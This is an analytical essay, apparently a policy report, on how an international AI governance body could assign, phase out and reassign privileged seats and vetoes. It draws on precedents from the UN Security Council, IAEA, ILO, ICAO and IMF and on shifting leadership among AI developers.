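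A promised vote on ending a protected power can still work if the holder of that power has no say in it. Portugal's 1976 constitution gave officers from the revolution a council that advised the president and acted as a constitutional court. Albertus and Menaldo note that nobody could amend the constitution for at least five years. In 1982 the elected parliament abolished the council by a two-thirds majority, and the officers had no vote in the decision.

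Holders of protected powers can also use their position to make reform harder before any deadline. After Kenya's transition, the ruling party feared losing control of constitutional reform, so it moved the power to start reform from civil society back to parliament, which it dominated. In the 1990s, Bolivia's parliament raised the majorities needed for constitutional change because popular pressure for reform was growing. A sunset clause on a special role in an AI charter would therefore need protection from the role's holder, such as a rule that only a large majority of the other members could extend the role.

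A leader may refuse such terms. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to join a body for ten years. Membership is worth 8 a year with a veto and 4 without one, while staying out is worth 6. If the veto lasts n years and the developer must remain a member afterwards, joining is worth:

8n + 4(10 − n) = 40 + 4n

Staying out is worth 60 to the developer, so it refuses any veto that lasts less than five years. A promise to vote later would be more attractive to the developer if it expected to win or block the vote, but the promise would then be less useful to everyone else.

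If the developer can leave when its veto expires, joining is worth 8n + 6(10 − n), or 60 + 2n. It will accept even a short veto, then leave. The body would gain a few years of cooperation, which might be valuable during a dangerous period, but not lasting control. To keep the developer, the other members would have to use those years to make membership without a veto worth more than 6, or reduce the value of staying out.

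A developer that expects to pull far ahead might readily accept a sunset clause on its veto because it thinks it won't need the veto by then. Its agreement would be weak evidence that it intends to stay. The other members could better judge its intentions by whether it also accepted penalties for leaving, such as losing access to their chips.

Designers can make the change less abrupt by reducing the role in stages. A veto could last three years, become a power to delay decisions for the next two, and then become an ordinary vote. The holder would have time to find allies and test whether the body treated it fairly, and the other members would not face a single date on which the holder had a strong reason to leave. Each stage should begin automatically, because requiring a new vote would give the holder another chance to stop the process.

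Protected powers could also end when a specified event occurs, as with the transitional founder seats that Thomas would allow on an American standards board. An event can follow changes in technology better than a date can, but someone has to decide whether it has happened. If the powers end when a developer no longer leads the field, that developer will dispute how leadership is measured. An independent panel could settle the question, with a fixed date as a backstop.

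## How existing bodies reassign seats when power shifts

International bodies fill their privileged seats in four main ways. A founding treaty can name the holders. It can set a standard, such as being "most advanced" in a technology, and let the body decide who meets it. It can reserve seats for a class of countries and let all the members elect the holders. Or it can use a formula that ties votes to measurements such as national income. As countries have risen and declined under all four rules, bodies have usually let newcomers in by adding seats or votes, and established holders have seldom lost their places.

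### Named holders on the Security Council

The UN Charter still lists the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members of the Security Council. The government in Beijing had ruled mainland China since 1949, but the government in Taiwan kept the Chinese seat and its veto until October 1971, when the General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to recognise the Beijing government as China's only lawful representative. Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991. President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, most of the other former Soviet republics supported him, and nobody forced a vote.

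Neither change needed an amendment to the Charter, because each settled who represented an existing member. A country that becomes powerful in its own right cannot gain a permanent seat this way. Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order*, points out that on one widely used index of national capability, Japan has outranked France and the United Kingdom since roughly the 1970s. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seats, although in 2010 they together paid about 20% of the UN's regular budget, while China and Russia paid less than 5%.

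The UN Security Council has grown only once, by four elected seats, which the General Assembly approved in December 1963 by 97 votes to 11. Among the permanent members, only the Chinese government in Taiwan voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the Charter amendment by the end of August 1965.

Permanent members can therefore change their minds when a large majority wants reform. But they gave up very little in this reform. They kept their seats and vetoes, and their combined power on the Shapley-Shubik index fell only from 98.7% to 98.1%. In *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, Yokota (2026) separates political support, negotiation over a text, adoption and ratification, and warns that success at an early stage doesn't remove the need for the five permanent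 members to ratify.

### The state of reform talks in 2026

On 22 September 2026, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the G4, renewed their call for permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Зеркало.az's *Совет Безопасности после 1945 года* describes their plan to expand the Council from 15 members to 25 or 26. Six of the new seats would be permanent, with two each for Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and one each for Latin America and the Western group. The new permanent members would not use a veto at first, and governments would consider after 15 years whether to grant one.

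African governments presented their own model in 2026 and insist on full status for new permanent members. A group that includes Italy, Pakistan, Mexico and South Korea opposes any new permanent seats because, it argues, they would create another privileged group. It prefers longer or renewable terms for elected members.

India's position shows how hard the veto makes a compromise. In October its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said that permanent members without a veto would be "second-class", according to The New Indian Express' *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be ‘second-class’*. Yet India belongs to the G4, which would accept that status for 15 years. The wait makes sense if India expects to receive the veto afterwards, but the five current permanent members would probably have to agree again, since Charter amendments need their ratification. Harish also argued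 that the 1965 enlargement strengthened the permanent members because they faced ten elected members instead of six. The power indices show that it weakened them, but so slightly that his broader complaint about who controls decisions still holds.

The permanent members also disagree about who deserves promotion. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told the General Assembly in September that Russia supported India and Brazil but opposed new seats for Germany and Japan, ETV Bharat (2026) reported. He added that reform must not reduce the permanent members' privileges. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed negotiating a text or setting deadlines before governments reach a clear consensus, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). He spoke favourably of rotating seats for regions. By insisting on consensus before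 a text is drafted, a permanent member may be able to block reform without having to refuse ratification.

Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, intends to lead the Security Council reform process himself, according to IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026). In July, India complained that 17 rounds of talks had produced no concrete outcome, Pandey reports in *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*.

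Wang's plan would let a large majority override a single permanent member. An override would need the votes of 15 of the 21 members of an enlarged Council and two-thirds of the General Assembly, and any two permanent members acting together could still block a resolution. The plan would also replace the ten elected seats with permanent seats for G20 members, so the list of permanent members would be longer but still fixed. A country that overtook Argentina or Italy in 2050 would lack a permanent seat, as India does now.

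### The nuclear agency's "most advanced" members

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves seats on its Board of Governors for states with advanced nuclear technology, without naming the states in its Statute. Under Article VI, the outgoing board chooses the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" each year. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the board also chooses the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22 governors for two years, and they cannot serve two terms in a row.

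The ten could in theory change every year, but the countries that hold the seats help decide whether to renew them. By 1969 the American delegate was describing the holders as "11 de facto permanent members", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the agency's archives. Since 2015 Iran has repeatedly complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

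Governments argued about the standard while negotiating the agency's creation in 1955 and 1956. Burma feared that a few countries would gain a monopoly. Egypt wanted proof from countries that claimed to be the most advanced. India warned that a Board dominated by industrial powers would create "a colonial situation". Belgium, then a leading supplier of uranium, argued that producers had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without their material.

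Four uranium producers, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, took turns in two seats on the first Boards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A 1973 amendment abolished that category, but all four countries could still compete for elected seats. The same amendment enlarged the Board and raised the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine, which made room for West Germany and Italy.

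| Change to the Board | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Two more elected seats | 1961 | 1963 |
| Nine "most advanced" members and a Board of 34 | 1970 | 1973 |
| A tenth "most advanced" member, for China | 1984 | 1989, but China took its seat in 1984 |
| More elected seats, after demands that began in 1977 | 1999 | Not yet |

The last two rows show how differently the Board treated a powerful newcomer and a group of weaker countries. When China joined, the Board recommended a seat for it unanimously and without discussion. No member had to give up its seat, because the amendment increased the number of "most advanced" members to ten. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries had already spent seven years asking for more elected seats. They pointed out that Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15% of the Board's seats. The United States replied that technical advancement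 and financial contributions should count as well as geography.

The 1999 amendment that was supposed to settle this dispute may never take effect, because the number of acceptances it needs has grown at least as fast as the number it has received. Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it. Sixty had done so by 2017 and 68 by 2025, about one more each year. As new countries joined the agency, the number required rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, slightly more than one a year.

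Several governments tried to replace the Board's judgement with measurements. Belgium proposed in 1969 that the Board count power-generating capacity and work on nuclear fuel. Spain proposed in 1982 that the seats go to the countries with the most generating capacity, based on figures the agency had checked. In 1988 a working group tested six ways of dividing the seats and concluded that no single factor would produce an ideal Board. Another group of experts in the 1990s found fair support for a set of criteria but could not agree on how much weight to give each.

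The vague standard therefore survived, and it gives the Board considerable freedom. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the most advanced member in Africa, although South Africa's nuclear industry was much larger. Opposition to apartheid explains the switch better than any change in technology. Germany stayed on the Board after closing its last power reactors in 2023. Its place is defensible because it still enriches uranium, but a rule based on nuclear electricity generation would have removed it.

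An AI body could borrow the IAEA's standard by reserving seats for the members "most advanced" in AI, but it would do better not to let the current seat holders decide who qualifies. An independent panel could publish the evidence and name the leaders, and the seats could go to them unless a large majority of the other members objected. The panel would have to settle early whether "advanced" meant the best models, the most computing power or the widest use, since different countries or companies might lead on each.

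### The labour organisation's list of ten

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards, reserves ten of the 28 government seats on its Governing Body for members "of chief industrial importance". They are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Governing Body decides who belongs on the list after an impartial committee considers the question, and a country that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's annual conference.

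In 1919 an organising committee chose eight countries for the first list, including Belgium and Switzerland but not India. India objected almost immediately, saying that it had a huge industrial workforce and one of the world's largest railway networks. The dispute was partly about whether to use totals, which favoured India, or figures per inhabitant, which favoured small industrial countries. In 1922 the Council of the League of Nations, which then had the power to settle such disputes, put India and Canada on a revised list, and Switzerland lost its place.

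India succeeded within three years partly because it could take its case to an outside body, the League Council. Most of the Council's members were not competing for the contested places, although some were on the list themselves. Belgium and Canada have since dropped off the list, and Brazil has joined it.

Abolishing reserved seats has proved much harder than changing who holds them. In 1986 the ILO's conference adopted an amendment that would end the ten reserved seats. The amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten countries that hold those seats. No single country can veto it, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council can block a change to the UN Charter. Even so, by 2024 fewer than five of the ten had accepted it.

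### Elections to the civil aviation council

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical rules for air travel between countries. Its Assembly, in which every member has one vote, elects a Council of 36 states every three years. The seats are divided among three categories: states of chief importance in air transport, states that contribute most to facilities such as air traffic control, and states that ensure every major region is represented. Seats are reserved for each category, but a country must still win enough votes to hold one.

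A rising country can move up under the rule without an amendment. China moved from the second class to the first in 2004, as its airlines and airports grew.

A single vote can also remove a large state from the ICAO Council. In October 2022 Russia received 80 votes for a seat in the class for states of chief importance in air transport, six fewer than it needed, and lost its place on the Council. It ran again in 2025 and failed. Russia's importance in air transport had not collapsed in 2022, but it had invaded Ukraine that year, and its airlines had kept hundreds of aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies. Russia kept its places on the IAEA's Board and the Security Council, where seats are allocated under different rules.

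Election results therefore reflect both a country's importance and other members' opinion of it. This may be desirable for a safety body, whose members have good reason not to let a state that breaks the rules help enforce them. It is less useful when the body depends on the cooperation of a leading but unpopular state. Russia stayed in ICAO without its Council seat, perhaps because its airlines still needed international routes. A leading AI state that lost an election might see less reason to stay.

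### The Monetary Fund's formula and the American veto

Each member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a quota, which determines how much it pays in and most of its votes. The Fund uses a formula to guide the size of quotas:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is a country's share of the world total. Openness is the sum of its payments to and receipts from other countries, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly reduces the shares of the largest economies once the Fund has rescaled the results to total 100%.

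A country's share depends heavily on which measures the formula uses. Suppose a country produces 10% of the world's output at market exchange rates, but 20% after adjusting for its lower prices. The formula weights the market figure at 60% and the adjusted figure at 40%, which gives the country a GDP share of 14%. If the formula used only adjusted figures, the share would be 20%. Large developing countries therefore tend to gain when adjusted output gets more weight, and small trading economies tend to gain when openness does.

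The IMF's quota formula does not change members' quotas automatically. The IMF reviews quotas at least every five years, and any change needs 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any change. China's actual share is less than half of what it would be under the formula. Intelsat's shares, by contrast, followed each country's use of the satellites.

The United States has kept its veto at the IMF despite a long decline in its share of the votes. The most important decisions originally required 80% of the votes. When the American share was about to fall below the 20% needed to block them, the members agreed to raise the threshold to 85%, through an amendment that took effect in 1978. A body can therefore reduce a member's share of the votes under a formula and still preserve its veto by changing the threshold.

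The 2010 reform shows how the American veto can delay a change in voting power. In December of that year the Fund's governors agreed to double total quotas, shift about six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing developing countries and make every seat on the executive board elective. China would become the third-largest member. The United States had helped to negotiate the deal and would keep its veto, but Congress did not approve the changes until December 2015. They took effect the following month, more than five years after the governors' vote. As with the League of Nations and the seabed agreement, the American government had accepted terms that legislators did not readily approve.

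In the IMF's latest completed quota review, in December 2023, the governors agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which increases the Fund's resources but leaves each member's share of the votes unchanged. They postponed a decision on a new quota formula. Fully applying the existing formula would bring the American share close to 15%, the level at which the United States would lose its veto, so it has a strong reason to prefer equal increases.

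### Why some institutions adapt faster

Two bodies that share one of the four rules can still change at different speeds. Lipscy (2015), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, attributes the difference to competition. If members can easily get the same service elsewhere, a dissatisfied country can threaten to leave or to spend its money on an alternative. The institution must then give that country more influence or risk becoming irrelevant. If there is no good alternative, the threat isn't credible, and the countries with the most votes can ignore it.

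The World Bank has more competitors than the IMF because many governments, charities and banks can also give development aid. The IMF handles international financial crises, which takes worldwide monitoring, large sums at short notice and political cover for unpopular conditions, and it is hard to build a second institution that can provide all three.

In the 1980s Japan had the world's second-largest economy and wanted a matching share of votes in the World Bank and the IMF, along with more Japanese staff and recognition for its ideas about development. It threatened to withhold money if it did not get them. Lipscy finds that Japan achieved its aims much faster in the World Bank. It became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but reached joint second place in the IMF, alongside Germany, only in 1992. *Explaining Institutional Change* stresses that the two institutions have the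 same members and the same internal rules, so membership and rules can't explain the difference in speed. Other differences might. For example, governments may have cared more about control of the IMF.

The countries that won the Second World War still have an advantage in many institutions. For decades Germany, Italy and Japan had smaller shares of IMF votes, relative to the size of their economies, than the wartime Allies in the G7. In 2012 France had 337 senior officials in international organisations, Germany had 260, and Japan had 49, fewer than half as many as Australia.

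Lipscy's other cases, which include the European Union, Intelsat and the organisation that manages internet domain names, show that competition can also break an institution apart. In 1926 the League of Nations offered Germany a permanent seat on its Council. Brazil and Spain wanted one too. The League offered them "semi-permanent" seats, which they could hold indefinitely if the Assembly kept electing them. Both refused and announced that they would leave. Spain changed its mind, but Brazil left and never returned. This precedent may be relevant to the G4 if opponents offer them renewable seats instead of permanent ones.

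The United States had no more success at UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. It paid the largest share of the budget but had one vote, and other countries often outvoted it. In 1984 it demanded that decisions have the support of the main contributors. The other members refused, and the United States left for nearly twenty years. According to Lipscy, serious reform began only in 1999. An attractive outside option therefore doesn't guarantee concessions. The theory expects a competitive institution either to adapt or to lose members, so single cases like these can hardly refute it. The comparison between the IMF and the World Bank is much better evidence.

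### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a test

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, while the IMF's reform still needed approval from the US Congress. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including the United Kingdom, Germany and France, which joined despite American objections. Magunna argues in *Institutional Drift* that a lack of influence in the IMF and the World Bank encouraged non-Western countries to build parallel development banks.

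The AIIB fits Lipscy's theory in that the serious rival appeared in development lending. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa also agreed on a fund for financial crises in 2014. They resented the IMF but found it hard to do without, so a member could borrow more than 30% of its limit only if it also had an IMF programme.

The theory also predicts that the World Bank would respond faster than the IMF once the AIIB existed, and to some extent it did. In 2018 the World Bank's members agreed to raise China's voting share from about 4.5% to 5.7%, while the IMF's 2023 review left shares unchanged. But Congress approved the IMF reform in the same month that the AIIB's founding agreement took effect. If fear of Chinese institutions persuaded some legislators, the IMF was less sheltered from competition than Lipscy suggests. China also stayed in both older institutions, so the AIIB added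 to its options rather than replacing them.

China gave itself a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), the kind of protection it had objected to elsewhere. It holds more than a quarter of the votes, and the most important decisions need three-quarters. The United Kingdom joined with about 3% of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1%. Neither needed a guaranteed role to join, although lending to Asia put little of their own security or industry at risk.

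By the same reasoning, an AI body is more likely to adapt to new leaders if it has competitors. Standards for testing models are easy to duplicate, and SAFA, national institutes and WAICO could all issue their own. A standards body that ignored a new leading developer might soon lose business to another. A council that controlled the supply of advanced chips or enforced a worldwide halt would have no real competitor, so its founders could keep their privileges long after others had overtaken them. Such a council most needs an end date or an automatic way of reassigning seats.

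### The four rules compared

| Rule | Speed of change | Who controls it | What they can manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named holders (Security Council) | No new permanent member since 1945; a successor government can inherit a seat | The named holders, because each must ratify an amendment | Who counts as the successor to a seat; how long talks last before anyone drafts a text |
| A standard the body applies (IAEA, ILO) | Possible every year in the IAEA but usually slow; quick when the body can add a seat | The current governing body, with an appeal to all members in the ILO | The meaning of "most advanced" or "chief industrial importance"; the choice between totals and figures per inhabitant |
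| Election within a reserved class (ICAO) | Up to three years | All members, with one vote each | Voting blocs and exchanges of support; votes that punish conduct instead of measuring importance |
| A formula (IMF) | Reviews at least every five years, but the 2010 reform took more than five more to take effect | Members with 85% of the votes, which gives the United States a veto | The ingredients and their weights; the threshold for decisions; equal increases that leave shares unchanged |

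## How quickly the leading AI developers and states change

A rule for reassigning seats has to keep up with changes in who leads. The best AI model changes every couple of months, and the leading company changes roughly every three months. The United States has stayed ahead of other countries throughout.

### The top of the index

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for about a year from March 2023. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the top-ranked model has changed 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

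These figures count models, so they can include changes between two models from the same company. The September 2026 edition of the index also shows 17 changes, including the first, when Claude 3 Opus took the lead. In eight of them, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. In the other nine, the lead passed between companies, and every leader was OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The median time a company held the lead was about eleven weeks.

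| Company | Times it took the lead from another company | Share of days in the lead, 29 February 2024 to 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 73% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 23% |
| Google | 2 | 4% |

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's July table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September edition, Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7, well within the margin of error. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new results, so a body that reserved a seat for the leading company might have had to move it from OpenAI to Anthropic even though neither model had changed. The order may well have changed again since. The September edition predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's models led Arena's overall user ranking in late November.

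### Developers below the top

Positions change more below the top three companies. The table shows how far several models were behind the best one when they came out.

| Model | Release | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 11.6 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.6 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | 6.0 |
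| xAI's Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro (August version) | August 2026 | 7.3 |

Since September 2024 the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a gap of seven points is about six months of progress. Meta nearly caught up in 2024, fell most of a year behind in 2025 and has since closed about half of that gap. xAI first appears in the index in December 2024 and almost took the lead seven months later. Its models have since improved by another nine points, but the leaders have improved faster. Each company would have had a good claim to a seat at one time and a weaker claim a year earlier or later.

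Another way to measure a gap is by how much earlier the leader passed the same score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights (anyone can download and run it), came out in June 2026 with a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, so the real gap may be larger.

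By the same method, the best Chinese model was about one month behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The gap had grown to more than seven months by December 2025, then shrank to between four and five months when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The July gap is slightly less than the six months Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would need to catch up if American developers stopped.

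### Leading states

The ranking of countries has changed much less, although the index can still give odd results. At the end of 2023 the best model from France's Mistral scored 118, one point more than the best Chinese model. A council that gave two seats to the countries with the highest scores would have seated the United States and France. By September 2026 Mistral's best model was 15 points behind China's Kimi K3, a gap equal to about a year of progress.

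It is also unclear which country should get credit for a model. One of Epoch AI's tables lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom, where the laboratory is based, while the July table lists it under the United States, where its parent company is based. Under the first classification, Britain led the world for just over three weeks in late 2025. So short a lead would not prompt anyone to restructure an international council, but the British government could reasonably cite it when asking for a seat.

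Model scores also leave out most of what makes a state powerful in AI. The Netherlands has no leading model, but it makes machines that chipmakers need. Control over chips, electricity and data centres changes over years rather than weeks, so a list of leading states can probably stay accurate much longer than a list of leading companies.

### Who founded the industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, on 26 July 2023. Anthropic (2023) said that the Forum welcomed other developers of frontier models willing to collaborate on safety. But Confino (2023) reported that the founders would write its charter and consider new members themselves.

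Three of the four founders were good choices, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held every record on Epoch's index from GPT-4 onwards. Microsoft's own best model in 2023 was 19 points behind GPT-4, and the company was probably included because it was OpenAI's main backer at the time. The founders did not include Meta, which had released Llama 2 eight days earlier and came within a point of the lead a year later. DeepSeek and xAI, which also came close later, had no models on the index yet.

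The Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model would have been hard to use as a membership rule. McKay's *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Establish Frontier Model Forum* describes such models as the most advanced systems, which "currently exceed the capabilities of existing models". Under a strict reading, a model stops qualifying as soon as a better one appears, which has usually taken about seven weeks.

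SAFA's founders are the same group without Microsoft. The White House accord of September 2026 has a wider membership, including Nvidia and the five American developers with the highest scores at the start of that month (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta). Nvidia's best model was 19 points behind the leader, but the other developers need its chips.

No Chinese company founded the Forum, planned SAFA or signed the accord. That makes sense for a body under American law, but Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the eight highest-scoring developers in September 2026. Rules written by any of these groups would not bind those three companies unless a government also applied the rules to foreign models.

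### Five seats under three rules

Suppose a body has five company seats to fill at the end of 2023, at the end of 2024 and in September 2026. It could use one of three rules:

- The founders keep their seats. They are the Forum's four founders and Mistral, the highest-scoring developer outside the Forum at the end of 2023.
- The seats go to the five developers with the highest-scoring released models on Epoch's index.
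- Every developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Thomas's design, gets a vote, and together they elect five representatives.

| Rule | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed founders | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral | The same five | The same five |
| Top five on the index | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, 01.AI, Google | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba |
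| Election above 10²⁶ | No known voters | No known voters | OpenAI and xAI can vote, and probably Anthropic, Google and a few others |

Under the first rule, Microsoft and Mistral still have seats in 2026, although their best models on the index are 31 and 20 points behind the leader. Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta have no seats.

The index rule keeps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google throughout but replaces the other two companies each time. Small margins decide the fifth seat. Google beat Stability AI by 0.14 points in 2023, Microsoft beat xAI by 0.28 in 2024, and Alibaba beat xAI by 0.27 in 2026. DeepSeek earned its 2024 seat with a model released on 26 December, so a body that checked the index a week earlier would have seated xAI instead. If the body excluded foreign companies, as Thomas recommends, xAI and Meta would replace Moonshot and Alibaba in 2026.

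The election rule would initially have left the board empty. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 crossed it in February 2025. Even in 2026 there may be only about as many voters as seats, in which case each company could elect itself. The rule also excludes DeepSeek, whose first V4 Pro model took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below even a threshold ten times lower.

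The results suggest mixing the rules. The three companies that stay near the top could each hold a seat for a few years at a time, and the other qualifying developers could jointly elect two representatives. No company would gain or lose a seat over a fraction of a point, and a newcomer would have a vote for representatives before it reached the top five.

### How companies could game the yardsticks

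A compute threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train better models with less compute. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 138 on the index. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek used about a fortieth as much compute to train V4 Pro, which scored almost 12 points higher. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a company whose only model was GPT-5 could have led the index in August 2025 without qualifying for a vote.

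A developer could also stay below the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek has made models this way from R1, though not to avoid a rule. If only the small model's training counted, an outside developer could benefit from someone else's large training run and remain exempt. Enforcement would also be difficult. Epoch's July table has no compute estimate for most of the leading models of 2026, so the body would need to audit companies or trust the figures they report.

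Benchmark scores are closer to what a safety body cares about, but they depend on how testers run the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, under the standard setup. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls, R&D World reports. Both results are informative, but a company seeking a seat would submit the higher one.

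The choice of tests also affects the ranking. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra came fourth on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, third on a coding index and last on a set of difficult academic questions, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch warns that a specialised model may have a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. A developer of AI for designing viruses, for instance, might matter more to a safety board than the company ranked fifth, yet never rank near the top of a general index.

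Companies can also decide what testers see. Epoch gives a model a general score only if it has results from at least four benchmarks, and it reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. These measures don't help with a model that a company uses internally and never releases. A developer could therefore be well ahead of its public score, and a rule based on released models would not reflect that lead until the developer chose to release a stronger model.

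Revenue is harder to fake because auditors check it. Thomas notes that Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation defines frontier developers partly by company-wide financial tests. But revenue lags capability. A start-up could build a dangerous model before it had many customers, and a developer that gives its weights away might never earn much from them. A large company could also count its AI income as part of its search or cloud business. A company that had fallen behind would keep its seat for as long as its customers stayed.

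How companies cheat depends on what membership brings. If the seat is valuable and the obligations are light, they will try to look as capable as possible. They may also release models sooner, which a safety body should not encourage. If membership mainly means inspections and delays, they will try to look less capable than they are. One solution is to require every developer above a low threshold to follow the rules, and to use a separate test, applied less often, to decide who gets a seat.

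### If one developer pulled far ahead

OpenAI has had large leads before, but so far other developers have always caught up. At the end of 2023 it was five points ahead of Anthropic, or about ten months of progress at the pace then. A year later it was 7.5 points ahead of Google, but DeepSeek came within three points of it in January 2025.

When the lead moves around, companies have a reason to accept rules that restrain whoever is in front. Suppose a rule costs the leader 10 in each period and benefits every other developer by 4, because it gives them time to catch up and makes an accident less likely. A company that expects to lead with probability p gains, on average:

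4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p

A company will support the rule if it expects to lead less than about 29% of the time. Five companies that each expect to lead a fifth of the time would all support it. If companies judged their chances from Epoch's record since February 2024, Anthropic at 23% and Google at 4% would support the rule, but OpenAI at 73% would oppose it. For all of them to agree, the lead has to be shared fairly evenly as well as change often, and so far it has not been shared evenly.

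A developer that expected to lead permanently would oppose every such rule. The others on a five-seat board could outvote it four to one, but it could leave a voluntary body like SAFA. With a veto, it could stay and block the rule. The other developers might also no longer be able to scrutinise the leader effectively. Thomas expects companies to want their rivals scrutinised, but engineers whose own models are a year behind may not know what to test for. The board would then need the leader's expertise as well as its cooperation.

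One advantage of a long lead would be that the leader could take more care. A thirty-day review before release, the longest that Google proposed, would take up more than half the lead of a model expected to stay on top for seven weeks, but about 8% of a company's one-year lead. A leader with a long lead might therefore accept long safety reviews, provided that its rivals could not use them to learn its methods.

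The founding rules could prepare for one company pulling far ahead while the developers are still close together and none knows who will lead. If independent testers with access to unreleased models found that a company was more than a year ahead, its vote and any veto over rules for its own models could lapse automatically, and the government supervisor could take over those decisions. A company already far ahead would be unlikely to agree to such a rule.

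## Whether unequal roles can be justified

A leading developer or state that would do well outside the body can often get a veto by refusing to join without one. The other members may be sensible to agree, but that doesn't settle whether the body has any right to govern them. Handing a wallet to an armed robber is also sensible, but it gives the robber no right to the money.

The usual argument for guaranteed roles, which the sponsors of the UN Charter also relied on in 1945, goes like this:

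1. The body would prevent grave harm.
2. It can do so only if the leading states or developers belong to it.
3. They will not join on equal terms.
4. Everyone else therefore has reason to accept unequal terms.

### Whether the premises hold

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule. Its officials must be morally justified in making and enforcing rules, and other people must have moral reasons to comply, or at least not interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. One of their tests is comparative benefit. An institution's claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly more good and switching to it would not be too burdensome. An AI council with vetoes would therefore need to do better than any feasible council without them, not just better than no council.

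A veto can also destroy the benefit that justifies it. Buchanan and Keohane think the Security Council is less legitimate if its voting rule leaves it unable to stop mass violations of human rights, since stopping them is now one of its main goals. An AI body that could not act against the country with the most dangerous project would have the same defect. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose partly avoids this problem because its ban would stay in force during a deadlock.

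A worldwide halt would have to include the leading AI developers and states. That is a reason to bind them, but not yet a reason to give them extra votes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. If he is right, the leading developers and states also need the other countries, and those countries should get something for their cooperation.

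The American government's current position offers little support for the claim that leading states would join on unequal terms. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council to share best practices and not to set up "a global regulatory scheme". Both objected to global regulation itself, and neither complained about how many votes the United States would get. Other states gain nothing by offering a leading state privileges if it would refuse to join on any terms.

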